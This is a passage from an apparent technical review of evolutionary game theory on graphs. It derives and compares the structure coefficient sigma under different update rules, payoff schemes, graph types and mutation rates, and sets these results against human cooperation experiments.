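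| Average relatedness of the helper to | BD | DB |
|---|---|---|
| the recipient | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| those who lose places because of the benefit | 0.31 | -0.03 |
| those who keep places because of the cost | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Resulting condition | -0.17b - 0.86c > 0 | 0.17b - 0.69c > 0 |

Under BD, half of the recipient's extra offspring replace the helper, whose relatedness to itself is 1. The other half replace the player two places away, whose relatedness to the helper is -0.37. The average, 0.31, is higher than the helper's relatedness to the recipient, so helping does more harm than good to the helper's relatives. Under DB the condition becomes b > 4c, which matches the exact value for this ring.

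Relatedness explains why the two effects cancel on every large regular graph. Without selection, each individual is the offspring of a random neighbour. The recipient's parent therefore occupied one of the neighbouring positions, so on average the helper is as closely related to the recipient as to the recipient's neighbours. Under BD, the recipient's offspring replace these neighbours. The gain and the loss are therefore equal, except for a small difference in finite populations that works against the helper.

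The 2007 results of Taylor, Day and Wild and of Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter agree with sigma because the two methods use the same ingredients. Under DB,

sigma = (1 - r2 + r1 - r3) / (1 - r2 - r1 + r3).

Defenders of inclusive fitness value it as an explanation, not only as a way to compute a threshold. It identifies which relatives gain and which lose, while sigma contains only the combined effect. They also argue that biologists can estimate relatedness from genetic data, and that the same principle applies to families, patches and graphs.

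In *The evolution of eusociality* (2010), Nowak, Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued that the inclusive fitness approach depends on restrictive assumptions, such as weak selection and additive effects, and that where it works it only reproduces the result of a direct calculation. More than 130 biologists replied in 2011 that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection.

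Most of this dispute does not affect the values of sigma on regular graphs. Both methods require the same coalescence times and, for these results, weak selection. Assuming additive effects doesn't really restrict the results here either, since every two-strategy game has a matching donation game that favours the same strategy. The relatedness account explains more about causes, and sigma is more convenient for comparing games.

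### Survival instead of reproduction

BD and DB differ in where payoff matters as well as in the order of birth and death, so the order may not be what changes sigma. Payoff affects the choice from the whole population under BD and the choice among neighbours under DB. We can separate the effects of these two differences by letting payoff improve survival instead of reproduction.

- **BD with payoff in survival:** a random individual reproduces, and one of its neighbours dies to make room. Neighbours with lower fitness are more likely to die.
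- **DB with payoff in survival:** one individual out of the whole population dies, more likely one with low fitness, and the offspring of a random neighbour fills the place.

If the chance of dying is inversely proportional to fitness, the following are the one-step probabilities for the ring of six with three cooperators side by side, b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.1.

| Rule | Payoff affects a choice | Gain a cooperator | Lose a cooperator | sigma, large N |
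|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB, payoff in reproduction | among neighbours | 0.178 | 0.157 | (k + 1)/(k - 1) |
| BD, payoff in survival | among neighbours | 0.176 | 0.155 | (k + 1)/(k - 1) |
| BD, payoff in reproduction | from everybody | 0.160 | 0.174 | 1 |
| DB, payoff in survival | from everybody | 0.158 | 0.172 | 1 |

The order of birth and death barely affects these numbers. Under BD with payoff in survival, when an individual escapes death, another neighbour of the same parent dies instead. This rival is again two steps away, so the exact condition and sigma are the same as under ordinary DB for every N. Under DB with payoff in survival, an individual that stays alive prevents a neighbour's offspring from taking its place. The rival is that neighbour, one step away as under ordinary BD, and sigma is (N - 2)/N.

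Under these four rules, cooperation benefits only if payoff affects the choice among neighbours, whether those neighbours compete to reproduce or to survive. If payoff affects both steps equally, the two conditions add together and the critical ratio on a large graph is 2k.

Débarre, Hauert and Doebeli examined effects on both fecundity and survival in *Social evolution in structured populations* (2014). Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2015) found the same duality for mutants whose advantage is constant rather than determined by a game. On regular graphs, such a mutant has the same fixation probability as in a well-mixed population if its advantage is in its birth rate under BD or in its death rate under DB.

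A payoff-dependent choice from the whole population does not always hurt cooperation. The effect depends on which individual the offspring displaces. Under the shift rule that Pavlogiannis and colleagues study, an individual reproduces in proportion to fitness and places its offspring beside itself, a random individual anywhere dies, and everyone in between moves over by one place. The individual that dies is on average unrelated to the helper, so helping a neighbour no longer displaces relatives. On a large ring nearly all neighbours share a strategy, and b > c is enough for cooperation, which corresponds to an infinite sigma.

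The advantage did not extend to a square grid, because moving whole rows of individuals broke up the clusters. Pavlogiannis and colleagues restored it in simulations by making different types repel each other, so that individuals moved along paths that kept clusters together. With strong enough repulsion, cooperators did better than defectors even when b/c was below 4. These simulations used strong selection, so they do not give a value of sigma. But they show that an update rule can help or harm cooperation by changing the clusters as well as by changing who competes with whom.

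### Mixing the two rules

Real populations need not follow only one rule. Zukewich, Kurella, Doebeli and Hauert (2013) let each step be DB with probability delta and BD otherwise. As Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, they found that cooperation succeeds on regular graphs when

b/c > k/delta.

The result holds for large N, and we can recover it from the two exact conditions. Each step contributes its own condition, so the mixture adds them with weights delta and 1 - delta:

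delta × [b(N/k - 2) - c(N - 2)] + (1 - delta) × [-b - c(N - 1)] > 0.

For large N, the terms with N dominate and leave b × delta/k > c. Converting the critical ratio gives

sigma = (k + delta)/(k - delta).

Without the approximation, the same condition gives

sigma = [(k + delta)N - 2k(1 + delta)] / [(k - delta)N],

which equals the exact DB value at delta = 1 and the exact BD value at delta = 0. Sigma exceeds 1 only when N > k(1 + delta)/delta.

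With k = 4 and delta = 0.5, sigma is 4.5/3.5, or 9/7, and the critical ratio is 8. Therefore, replacing half of the DB steps with BD steps has the same effect on sigma as doubling the number of neighbours under pure DB. The table gives other values for k = 4.

| delta | sigma, large N | (b/c)*, large N | sigma exceeds 1 only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DB) | 1.67 | 4 | N > 8 |
| 2/3 | 1.40 | 6 | N > 10 |
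| 1/2 | 1.29 | 8 | N > 12 |
| 1/10 | 1.05 | 40 | N > 44 |
| 0 (BD) | 1 | none | never |

The row for 2/3 matches imitation. On regular graphs of any size, imitation has the same sigma as a mixture with delta = k/(k + 2). Under imitation, an individual may keep its own strategy, so it competes partly with its neighbours, as under BD, and its neighbours compete partly with each other, as under DB.

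Any positive delta makes cooperation possible in a large enough population, but the benefit must be very large when delta is small. Sigma also determines the effect on other games. For example, in the stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, cooperators are more abundant only if sigma is above 1.5, which for k = 4 requires more than 80 per cent of the steps to be DB.

Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, interpret the mixture biologically. In their model, an individual can die naturally and leave a vacancy for its neighbours, or a neighbour's offspring can displace it. Without natural deaths the process is BD, and it approaches DB as the natural death rate grows. Brewster and colleagues express this as delta = D/(f + D), where D is the natural death rate and f is the average fitness, which sets the birth rate. Substituting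 this into Zukewich and colleagues' formula gives a critical ratio of k × (1 + f/D). Cooperation should therefore succeed more easily where natural deaths are common, though Dew and Overton studied only mutants with constant fitness.

Mixing BD and DB can change a neutral mutant's chance of fixation from a particular place, even without a game. Brewster and colleagues prove that a neutral mutant in a random place fixes with probability 1/N on every graph and for every delta. From a particular place, the probability can rise with delta, fall, or switch between the two. In a star of seven, a neutral mutant at the centre fixes with probability 1/37 under BD and 1/2 under DB. At delta = 1/2, its probability is 1/7, and on any graph the probability at this delta is 1/N from every place. This is because any two neighbours replace each other equally often when the two rules have equal shares, so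 the expected number of mutants stays the same regardless of their positions. On regular graphs, this is true for every delta.

### Learners who copy nobody

Under all these rules, strategies pass from one individual to another. Under aspiration dynamics, individuals instead compare their payoff with a level they aspire to. They are more likely to switch to the other strategy when their payoff falls below that level, and they ignore their neighbours' payoffs.

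*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under aspiration dynamics, weak selection favours cooperators exactly when R + S > T + P. Sigma is therefore 1 for every population size and every graph on which nobody plays against themselves, including irregular graphs and graphs whose links have different strengths. The result holds even if individuals have different aspirations and react differently to disappointment.

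Nobody inherits a strategy from a neighbour, so when w = 0, individuals switch independently of each other and no clusters form. On average, each individual meets cooperators and defectors equally often, and so expects (R + S)/2 from cooperating and (T + P)/2 from defecting. Individuals are more satisfied with the strategy that has the higher expected payoff, so fewer of them switch away from it.

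Sigma is 1 under aspiration dynamics for a different reason than under BD. Clusters form under BD, but competition cancels their benefit, while aspiration dynamics produces no clusters at all. The difference is visible in small populations, where sigma is (N - 2)/N under BD but remains 1 under aspiration dynamics.

Zhou and colleagues checked the result with simulations of 1,000 individuals who had six neighbours on average. They used random, regular and highly uneven networks, each with three ways of assigning strengths to the links. With S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the theory predicts a threshold of R = 6, and the simulations matched it in all nine cases.

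Cooperation can evolve in a prisoner's dilemma if people aspire to more when they defect than when they cooperate. In the donation game, if everybody reacts to disappointment in the same way, the difference in aspirations must exceed c. The sigma rule does not cover this case because it requires an update rule that treats the two strategies alike.

### Comparing oneself with others

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, let people take an interest in their neighbours' payoffs. The name may suggest a compromise between imitation and aspiration, but their model is DB with a different definition of fitness. An individual's own payoff u is replaced by

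u + lambda × (average payoff of its neighbours).

A positive lambda means that an individual benefits from its neighbours' success, and a negative lambda means that their success harms it. When lambda = 0, the model is ordinary DB.

In terms of coalescence times, their condition becomes

b × [t3 - t1 + lambda × (t4 - t2)] > c × [t2 + lambda × (t3 - t1)].

On a regular graph without triangles, a three-step walk cannot return to its start, so the recursion from the previous section gives t4 = N + N/k - 4. Both t3 - t1 and t4 - t2 are then N/k - 2. For large N, the critical ratio is

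(b/c)* = (k + lambda)/(1 + lambda)

when lambda is above -1, and conversion gives

sigma = (k + 1 + 2 × lambda)/(k - 1).

With k = 4, raising lambda from 0 to 0.5 lowers the critical ratio from 4 to 3, while lowering lambda to -0.5 raises the ratio to 7. A positive lambda helps cooperation because part of the benefit a cooperator gives away returns to its own fitness. At lambda = -1, an individual's fitness depends only on the difference between its own payoff and its neighbours' average. Sigma is then 1, and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

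Xiong and colleagues also allowed each individual its own lambda and searched by computer for the values that help cooperation most. On a random regular graph with 50 individuals and k = 4, the search lowered the critical ratio from 4.57 to 0. The resulting lambdas averaged about 50 because part of the population had extreme values. Across the networks they studied, most individuals had a weakly positive lambda. A critical ratio between 0 and 1 does not correspond to a positive sigma, because it violates the theorem's requirement that selection not disfavour cooperators in the game with S = 1 and zeros elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues did not calibrate lambda on human behaviour.

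### Which rule describes people?

Experimenters have tested cooperation on graphs with volunteers. In most of these experiments, each volunteer either cooperates with all neighbours or defects against all of them, then sees the neighbours' choices and payoffs before the next round.

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested the condition b/c > k. They arranged people on rings and linked each person to one, two or three players on each side. In a laboratory experiment with 109 students, b/c was 6 and k was 2. Over 50 rounds, cooperation remained high when the subjects kept their positions but declined when the experimenters reshuffled the positions before every round.

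In a second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds, with b/c and k each set to 2, 4 or 6. In the second half of the game, cooperation was stable on average in the treatments with b/c > k and continued to decline in the others. Cooperators formed clusters only when b/c exceeded k. Reshuffling again caused cooperation to decline, even when b/c was larger than k.

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the opposite result from an experiment in Zaragoza. In the experiment, 625 people played on a 25-by-25 grid with four neighbours each (k = 4), and another 604 played on an irregular network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. The payoffs were R = 7, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 0. On both networks, cooperation started at around 60 per cent, quickly fell to about 40 and settled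 near 30.

For a prisoner's dilemma that is not a donation game, Rand and colleagues compare k with

Q* = (P + S - R - T)/(R + S - P - T).

This is the b/c of the matching donation game. In Zaragoza it was 5.67, so the grid met their condition, but cooperation still declined. Rand and colleagues object that the researchers ran each network only once and that the high-school students may have experimented more than older subjects would. A player who switches at random can break up a cluster, much as a mutation does.

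*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, by Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, compares the Zaragoza grid with two smaller ones. A group from Plön ran 15 sessions on 4-by-4 grids, and a group in Madrid used a 13-by-13 grid with eight neighbours per player. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) later had 144 people play on 4-by-4 grids with Q* = 5 for *Do people imitate when making decisions?*. They expected cooperation because Q* exceeded k = 4. When cooperation fell to between 30 and 40 per cent, they suggested that the condition Q* > k might need revision.

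But b/c > k is only the large-population limit. For small grids, the exact DB formula from the previous section gives different thresholds.

| Experiment | Players per graph | k | b/c or Q* | Exact (b/c)* under DB | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | stable (pooled with next row) |
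| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | stable (pooled with previous row) |
| Plön | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | declined |
| Madrid | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | declined |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | declined |
| Zaragoza, grid | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | declined |

With 16 players, the critical ratio is 7, so the result of Grujić and Lenaerts does not contradict the theory, and the Zaragoza grid is the only result that does. Frequent random switching could explain the discrepancy, since it raises the critical ratio. When b/c > k, Rand and colleagues observed a switching rate of 5.1 per cent among cooperators surrounded by cooperators. They calculate that this rate raises the critical ratio from 4 to 4.99 for k = 4. In their treatments with b/c ≤ k, the rate was 14.1 per cent.

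The larger difficulty is that people may not follow DB or anything close to it. In Zaragoza, neighbours' payoffs did not predict subjects' next choices. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. People who had just defected responded little to their neighbours' cooperation, or became slightly less cooperative when there was more of it. Grujić and colleagues found this pattern, called moody conditional cooperation, in all three grid experiments.

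They also tested whether people copied the most successful player in their neighbourhood. Subjects' choices matched that player's previous choice between 63 and 76 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence for imitation, because with only two strategies many matches occur by chance. The researchers found about as many matches when they randomly rearranged the recorded players on the grid.

Grujić and Lenaerts tested imitation more directly by showing neighbours' payoffs to 80 subjects and hiding them from the other 64. Overall cooperation was similar in the two groups, but subjects who could see the payoffs were more likely to change their choice when a neighbour with the other strategy earned much more, and the effect grew with the payoff difference. This is evidence that payoffs influence people who can see them, though the researchers note that an emotional reaction to inequality could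 produce the same pattern. They consider pairwise comparison a more plausible description than rules that ignore payoff differences. That would be unfavourable to cooperation on networks, since pairwise comparison never gives sigma above 1 on a regular graph.

If people ignored payoffs, sigma would not exist, because changing R, S, T or P would have no effect on the long-run share of cooperators. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro (2012) modelled a population of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. In this model, the network had no effect on cooperation compared with a well-mixed population. The model does not explain why people switch from a cooperative mood to a defecting one, which *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) identifies as an open question.

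The success of b/c > k in the experiments of Rand and colleagues therefore does not prove that their subjects copied successful neighbours. When b > kc, a cooperator with a single cooperating neighbour earns more than if everybody defected. People who keep cooperating as long as they do not lose by it would respond to the same threshold. Rand and colleagues raise this possibility, and their experiments do not distinguish it from imitation.

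## Sigma on irregular graphs

On a regular graph, sigma under DB depends only on N and k. When individuals have different numbers of neighbours, sigma can depend on the whole pattern of links, so two graphs with the same list of degrees can have different values of sigma.

### One equation for every pair

In 2017, *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* extended the coalescence method to every connected graph, including weighted graphs, whose links differ in strength. With DB, average payoffs and rare mutation, sigma has the same formula as on regular graphs:

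sigma = (-t1 + t2 + t3) / (t1 + t2 - t3).

As before, t_n is the expected coalescence time for the two ends of an n-step random walk. The walk now starts at each individual with probability proportional to its degree, because individuals with more neighbours can fill more vacancies. Without selection, a mutant with six neighbours is twice as likely to take over as one with three, so events at its node get twice the weight.

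To compute sigma, we solve a system of N(N - 1)/2 linear coalescence equations, one for each pair of individuals, and average the solutions over random walks of one, two and three steps. On a weighted graph, the walk follows each link with a probability proportional to the link's weight.

A population of 1,000 has 499,500 unknowns. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues report that this size exceeds the memory of a personal laptop, and that the largest population solved so far has about 5,000 members. The limit depends on the method. If each individual has few neighbours, each equation contains only a few unknowns. The 2017 study used this, along with a close approximation, to solve graphs of 2,000 individuals with four neighbours each in two minutes on a 2011 laptop. Its largest network, with 5,253 people, took about three and a half hours on a cluster. Size is less of a problem for simulation,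 since a laptop can easily simulate a grid of 160,000.

The equations can also be rearranged to show which features of a graph matter. Let p_i be the probability that a two-step walk from individual i returns to i. This is the chance that a neighbour picked by i would pick i in return. Let M_i be the expected number of ticks until two ancestral lines that start together at i have separated and met again. If A is the average of M_i and B the average of M_i × p_i, both weighted by degree, then t1 = A - 1, t2 = A - 2 and t3 = A + B - 3. This gives

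sigma = (A + B - 4) / (A - B).

In a large graph where each individual's share of the links is small compared with p_i, A and B are so large that the 4 has little effect, and sigma is close to (1 + p)/(1 - p), where p = B/A is an average return probability. On a regular graph p = 1/k, which gives (k + 1)/(k - 1) again. Cooperation does best where people have close partners who also interact mainly with them.

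### The star

A star has one hub and N - 1 leaves, and the hub is every leaf's only neighbour. A walk with an odd number of steps ends at a random leaf if it starts at the hub, and at the hub if it starts at a leaf. One-step and three-step walks from the same node therefore have the same distribution of endpoints, so t1 = t3 and sigma = 1 under DB for every N of 3 or more. With five players, for example, t1 and t3 are both 2.2 and t2 is 1.2. Because sigma is 1, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation in the donation game.

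Tarnita and colleagues reached the same value by a different argument, which also covers frequent mutation. When a leaf dies, the hub fills the empty place regardless of its payoff. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it, and each of them has played only against that hub. If the hub cooperated, cooperating leaves earned R and defecting leaves earned T. If it defected, cooperating leaves earned S and defecting leaves earned P. Only the differences R - T and S - P can therefore affect the outcome, so sigma must be 1, the only value for which the sigma rule depends on just these two differences.

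Under BD the hub's payoff matters as well. For rare mutation, Tarnita and colleagues found

sigma = (N³ - 4N² + 8N - 8) / (N³ - 2N² + 8).

Sigma is about 0.69 for a star with five players, 0.83 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. It approaches 1 as the star grows but never reaches it. The formula applies when each player's payoff is the total from all its interactions and each mutant appears in a random place.

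### Joining stars

Small changes to a star can make cooperation possible. The table gives values under DB with average payoffs for graphs with many leaves.

| Graph | (b/c)* | sigma |
|---|---|---|
| one star | none | 1 |
| ceiling fan (a star whose leaves are linked in pairs) | 8 | 9/7 = 1.29 |
| wheel (a star whose leaves form a ring) | 7.69 | 1.30 |
| two stars, a leaf of one linked to the hub of the other | 3 | 2 |
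| two stars, linked leaf to leaf | 14/5 | 19/9 = 2.11 |
| two stars, linked hub to hub | 5/2 | 7/3 = 2.33 |
| many stars with all hubs linked to each other | 3/2 | 5 |

(For the leaf-to-leaf case, a figure in the 2017 study prints 3, but its appendix derives 14/5.)

We can work out the values for linked hubs without solving the full system, because each large star behaves almost like a single individual. The leaves copy the hub and the hub copies the leaves, so a star soon has only one strategy. After that it can change only if its hub dies and another hub fills the vacancy instead of one of the many leaves. Members of a cooperating star earn about b - c each, and members of a defecting star about 0. To first order in w, the ratio ρ_C/ρ_D is a product of three kinds of factor:

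- When the hub of a defecting star dies, a cooperating hub that earns b - c competes with leaves that earn nothing. In the reverse case a defecting hub that earns nothing competes with leaves that earn b - c. Cooperation therefore crosses between stars more often than defection, by a factor of 1 + 2w(b - c).
- The new strategy must then spread from the hub to the leaves. Since all the leaves play the same hub, the benefit drops out and only the cost remains, which gives a factor of 1 - wc.
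- The original mutant had to take over its own star first, and for the same reason this adds a factor of 1 - 2wc.

With m stars, the first two factors apply m - 1 times and the third applies once. Cooperation is favoured when (m - 1)(2b - 3c) > 2c, so

(b/c)* = (3m - 1)/(2m - 2) and sigma = (5m - 3)/(m + 1).

These agree with the limits that the 2017 study obtained from the linear equations. The disadvantage of the first takeover matters less as the number of stars grows. Individuals in this graph have about two neighbours on average, yet cooperation needs a benefit of only 1.5 times the cost when m is large. The condition b/c > k, with the mean degree in place of k, would therefore be too strict here and far too lenient for the ceiling fan, which has a mean degree of 3 and a critical ratio of 8.

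The critical ratio also depends on the graph's size. For a ceiling fan with n leaves, it is 4(6n - 7)/(3n - 16), which is 58 for six leaves and about 10 for twenty. With four leaves, the ratio is negative, so cooperation cannot succeed.

### Average or total payoffs

On a regular graph, switching from average to total payoffs only rescales w, but on an irregular graph it multiplies the payoffs of hubs by much more than those of leaves.

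The star under BD is one example. Consider a very large star in which half the leaves cooperate. The number of cooperators can change only across a link between a hub and a leaf with different strategies, and the hub is equally likely to be the cooperator or the defector. With average payoffs, a cooperating hub earns (R + S)/2 and the defecting leaf it faces earns T. A defecting hub earns (T + P)/2 and the cooperating leaf it faces earns S. Adding up the two cases, cooperators have the advantage when

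R + 3S > 3T + P,

so sigma is 1/3. The exact BD equations give 0.34 for a star of five. Spite then succeeds whenever the harm is more than about twice the cost, even in a very large population, whereas on the complete graph the harm must exceed N - 1 times the cost. With total payoffs, sigma on a large star is close to 1 and this advantage for spite disappears.

Under DB, the difference between average and total payoffs is even bigger on two large stars linked at their hubs. With average payoffs, the critical ratio is 5/2. With total payoffs, the hub of a cooperating star with n leaves earns about n(b - c), so it is far more likely than a defecting hub to replace the other hub when that one dies. The critical ratio then approaches 1 as n grows, and sigma increases without limit.

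Average payoffs suit individuals who divide a fixed amount of time among their contacts, while total payoffs suit those who play an additional game with each additional neighbour. The coalescence times are the same in both cases, but with totals sigma depends on more than t1, t2 and t3, because each individual's payoff has its own weight.

### Surveys of small and random graphs

The 2017 study calculated the critical ratio under DB with average payoffs for every unweighted graph of up to seven individuals.

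| Individuals | Connected graphs | Graphs with a positive critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 (17%) |
| 5 | 21 | 7 (33%) |
| 6 | 112 | 43 (38%) |
| 7 | 853 | 400 (47%) |

The only four-vertex graph that can support cooperation is a line, which has a critical ratio of 4. Some six-vertex graphs have the same degrees (3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1) but different critical ratios, so no formula based only on degrees can be exact.

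The same study then generated 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 individuals from ten models, including graphs with completely random links, small-world networks, and networks grown by preferential attachment, where newcomers tend to link to individuals who already have many links. The critical ratio was positive in 71 per cent of the graphs. This share depends on the mix of models and the density of links in each, so it isn't an estimate for natural populations.

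Cooperation became harder as the mean degree rose, and eventually impossible. Every positive critical ratio in this sample was above the mean degree, although the linked stars show that this does not hold for all graphs. Graphs with the same mean degree still differed considerably. An approximation proposed by Tomohiko Konno in 2011 replaces k with the expected degree of a random neighbour, which is higher than the mean degree because well-connected individuals have more neighbours. It worked reasonably well for many graphs, but the critical ratios still scattered widely around its predictions.

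### Human and animal networks

The study applied the same calculation to networks recorded among people.

| Network | People | Mean degree | (b/c)* | sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives, friends and coworkers in the Framingham Heart Study, 1971 | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 | 1.29 |
| Facebook contacts | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 1.04 |
| Coauthors in general relativity and quantum cosmology | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 1.36 |

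The first and third networks have the same mean degree, but cooperation needs a benefit about a fifth larger in Framingham. On the Facebook network, sigma is so close to 1 that the population behaves much like a well-mixed one. Selection hardly ever favours costly donation there, but it still favours cooperators in any game where R + S is clearly above T + P.

The animal data, on dolphins, macaques, zebras and wild asses, show that the results depend heavily on what counts as a link. The zebra and wild ass networks are dense and behave like well-mixed populations if every observed association counts equally, but the same herds can support cooperation if associations that occur more often than chance get far more weight than the rest.

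All these values rest on the assumption that strategies spread by DB along the recorded links. The experiments with volunteers described earlier give reason to doubt that strategies spread this way among people, so the values are more useful for comparing networks than for predicting how much any one group will cooperate.

### Isothermal graphs and effective degree

One large class of irregular graphs, the isothermal ones, has a simple formula for sigma. A weighted graph is isothermal if every individual's link strengths add up to the same total. Allen and colleagues interpret the strengths as time, so everyone spends the same total time interacting, but some divide it among many contacts and others spend it with one or two. A star cannot be isothermal, because the hub's total is the sum of all the leaves' totals.

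If w_ij is the share of time that i spends with j, the effective number of i's contacts is

κ_i = 1 / (sum over all j of w_ij²).

If individual i divides time equally among contacts, κ_i is the number of contacts, as on Durrett's lattices. Someone who spends 80 per cent of the time with one contact and 5 per cent with each of four others has κ_i = 1.54. On an isothermal graph, a two-step random walk from i returns to i with probability 1/κ_i.

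The effective degree of the whole graph, κ, is a harmonic mean of these numbers in which individual i has the weight M_i. As on regular graphs, M_i averages N, so t1 = N - 1 and t2 = N - 2. The third time is t3 = N + N/κ - 3, and

sigma = [(κ + 1)N - 4κ] / [(κ - 1)N].

This is the exact DB formula for regular graphs with κ in place of k. Cooperation again requires N > 2κ, and on a large graph it requires b/c > κ.

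Suppose that 100 people all know each other, but each has a link to one partner that is 100 times as strong as their other links. The mean degree is 99, but the effective degree is only 3.9. The critical ratio is 4.1 and sigma is 1.64. If all links were equally strong, sigma would be 0.98 and cooperation could never succeed. A large enough benefit can make cooperation succeed only if the link between partners is more than 2 + √N times as strong as the others, or 12 times here.

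A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest values, so a few people with very many contacts do little harm to cooperation. Allen and colleagues join a ring and a complete graph of equal size by very weak links. As both grow, the mean degree increases without limit, but the effective degree κ approaches 4, the harmonic mean of 2 and infinity. They also make the wheel isothermal by weakening the links to its hub, without adding or removing any. In the limit of a large wheel, this lowers κ to 2 and raises sigma from 1.30 to 3.

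None of this helps cooperation under BD. On an isothermal graph, all individuals are replaced equally often when w = 0, so DB and BD are the same neutral process, just as on regular graphs. The BD condition contains only t1 and t2, which don't depend on κ. Sigma under BD is therefore (N - 2)/N on every isothermal graph, however the strengths are distributed.

### Weakening the links between hubs

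Most networks are not isothermal, but changing the strengths of their links can still help cooperation. In *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) made the strength of each link inversely proportional to the product of the degrees of the two nodes it connects. This strengthens ties between people with few contacts and weakens those between hubs.

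To compare many networks, they derived an approximate formula for DB by ignoring correlations between neighbours' strategies:

(b/c)* ≈ (1 - 2q) / (p - 2q).

Here p is the average return probability, weighted by each individual's total link strength, and q is the sum of the squares of the individuals' shares of all link strength. The exact formula reduces to this one if M_i is the same for every individual, so the approximation is exact on regular graphs. It is less accurate when a few hubs dominate. For example, it gives 3 instead of 5/2 for two large stars linked at the hubs. In tests on networks of 10 to 100 individuals, it generally agreed with the exact solution to within 5 per cent, with larger errors on the smallest networks.

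Among nearly 30,000 random networks of 100 individuals, the new link strengths raised the share that can support cooperation from 79 to 87 per cent. The critical b/c ratio also fell in all 13 real networks tested. In a karate club with 34 members, it fell from 7.35 to 3.68, so sigma rose from 1.31 to 1.75. Networks with more unequal degrees needed a higher b/c when all links were equally strong, but the new strengths reversed this order, and the most unequal networks supported cooperation better than regular ones.

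### Birth-death updating and the place of the first mutant

Allen and colleagues left open whether BD could ever favour cooperation on a weighted graph that is not isothermal. Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, proves that it can, with average payoffs. The simplest case without an upper limit on sigma is a line of six players whose links have the strengths

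Q, q, 1, q, Q,

where q is much larger than 1 and Q is much larger than q. Player 3 sends nearly all its offspring to player 2. Player 2 sends nearly all of its own to player 1, whose only neighbour is player 2. Player 3's strategy therefore spreads to the other two, while almost nothing comes back to replace player 3. Players 4, 5 and 6 form a second group of the same kind. Each group soon has a single strategy, so members of a cooperating group earn about b - c and members of a defecting group about 0. The group that earns more sends its strategy across the weak middle link more often.

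As the differences in strength grow, the critical ratio approaches 1 and sigma increases without limit. Chowdhury proves that suitable strengths exist for any graph with at least six individuals and a path that visits each of them once. On smaller graphs, sigma has an upper limit, shown here for mutants that appear in random places.

| Graph | Lowest (b/c)* that BD can approach | Upper limit of sigma |
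|---|---|---|
| ring of four | 3 | 2 |
| ring of five | 3/2 | 5 |
| line of five | 7 | 4/3 |
| line of six or more | 1 | none |

The result depends on unequal strengths. Chowdhury cites earlier calculations in which BD did not help cooperation in the donation game on any unweighted graph of three to eight individuals.

Where mutants first appear also matters here. Unless a graph is regular or isothermal, BD sends more offspring to some places than to others, as in the three-player line in the opening section. In a star of 100 players without selection, 99 per cent of newborns land at the hub, where the next birth will almost certainly replace them. Under DB, every place receives equally many newborns on any graph.

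On the line of six, mutants that arise among newborns rarely appear at players 3 and 4, the only positions from which they are likely to take over a group. Sigma can still grow without limit, but this requires larger differences in strength. On the line of five, sigma can exceed 1 if mutants appear at random positions, but never if they arise among newborns.

In the examples where Chowdhury replaced average payoffs with totals, BD no longer favoured cooperation, however large the benefit, when mutants appeared in random places. But when mutants arose among newborns in one of these examples, a weighted ring of four, BD favoured cooperation if b/c was above about 1.40. With totals, players with stronger links earn more in a population of cooperators and so have more offspring. New defectors therefore arise in different places than new cooperators do in a population of defectors.

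## Where the rule changes or stops applying

Most of the sigma values so far assume rare mutation and very weak selection. The theorem also requires a smooth, unbiased update rule and a game between two players with two strategies. More mutation changes sigma, but the rule still holds. Relaxing the other conditions can add coefficients to the rule or mean that no rule of this form holds.

### Frequent mutation

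The proof holds for every mutation rate u above zero, but sigma depends on u. Tarnita and colleagues measured this dependence in the simulations described earlier, which used w = 0.005 and total payoffs.

| Graph | u | DB, simulated | DB, rare mutation | BD, simulated | BD, rare mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ring, N = 5 | 0.2 | 1.271 | 1.4 | 0.447 | 0.6 |
| star, N = 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.686 |
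| regular, k = 3, N = 6 | 0.1 | 0.937 | 1 | 0.601 | 0.667 |
| random, mean degree 2, N = 10 | 0.05 | 1.636 | not calculated | 0.559 | not calculated |

In every case with a rare-mutation value for comparison, mutation lowered sigma or left it unchanged. The text of the 2009 paper says the BD simulations on the ring confirm the rare-mutation value of 0.6. But the figure caption reports 0.447, about a quarter lower, which supports the caption's conclusion that sigma depends on the mutation rate.

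Allen, Traulsen and colleagues (2012), in *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs*, explain the shift. Mutation can separate neighbours who would otherwise have inherited the same strategy. Let g_n be the probability that the two ends of an n-step random walk are identical by descent, with no mutation since their common ancestor. Under DB, selection favours cooperation in the donation game when

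b × (g1 - g3) > c × (1 - g2).

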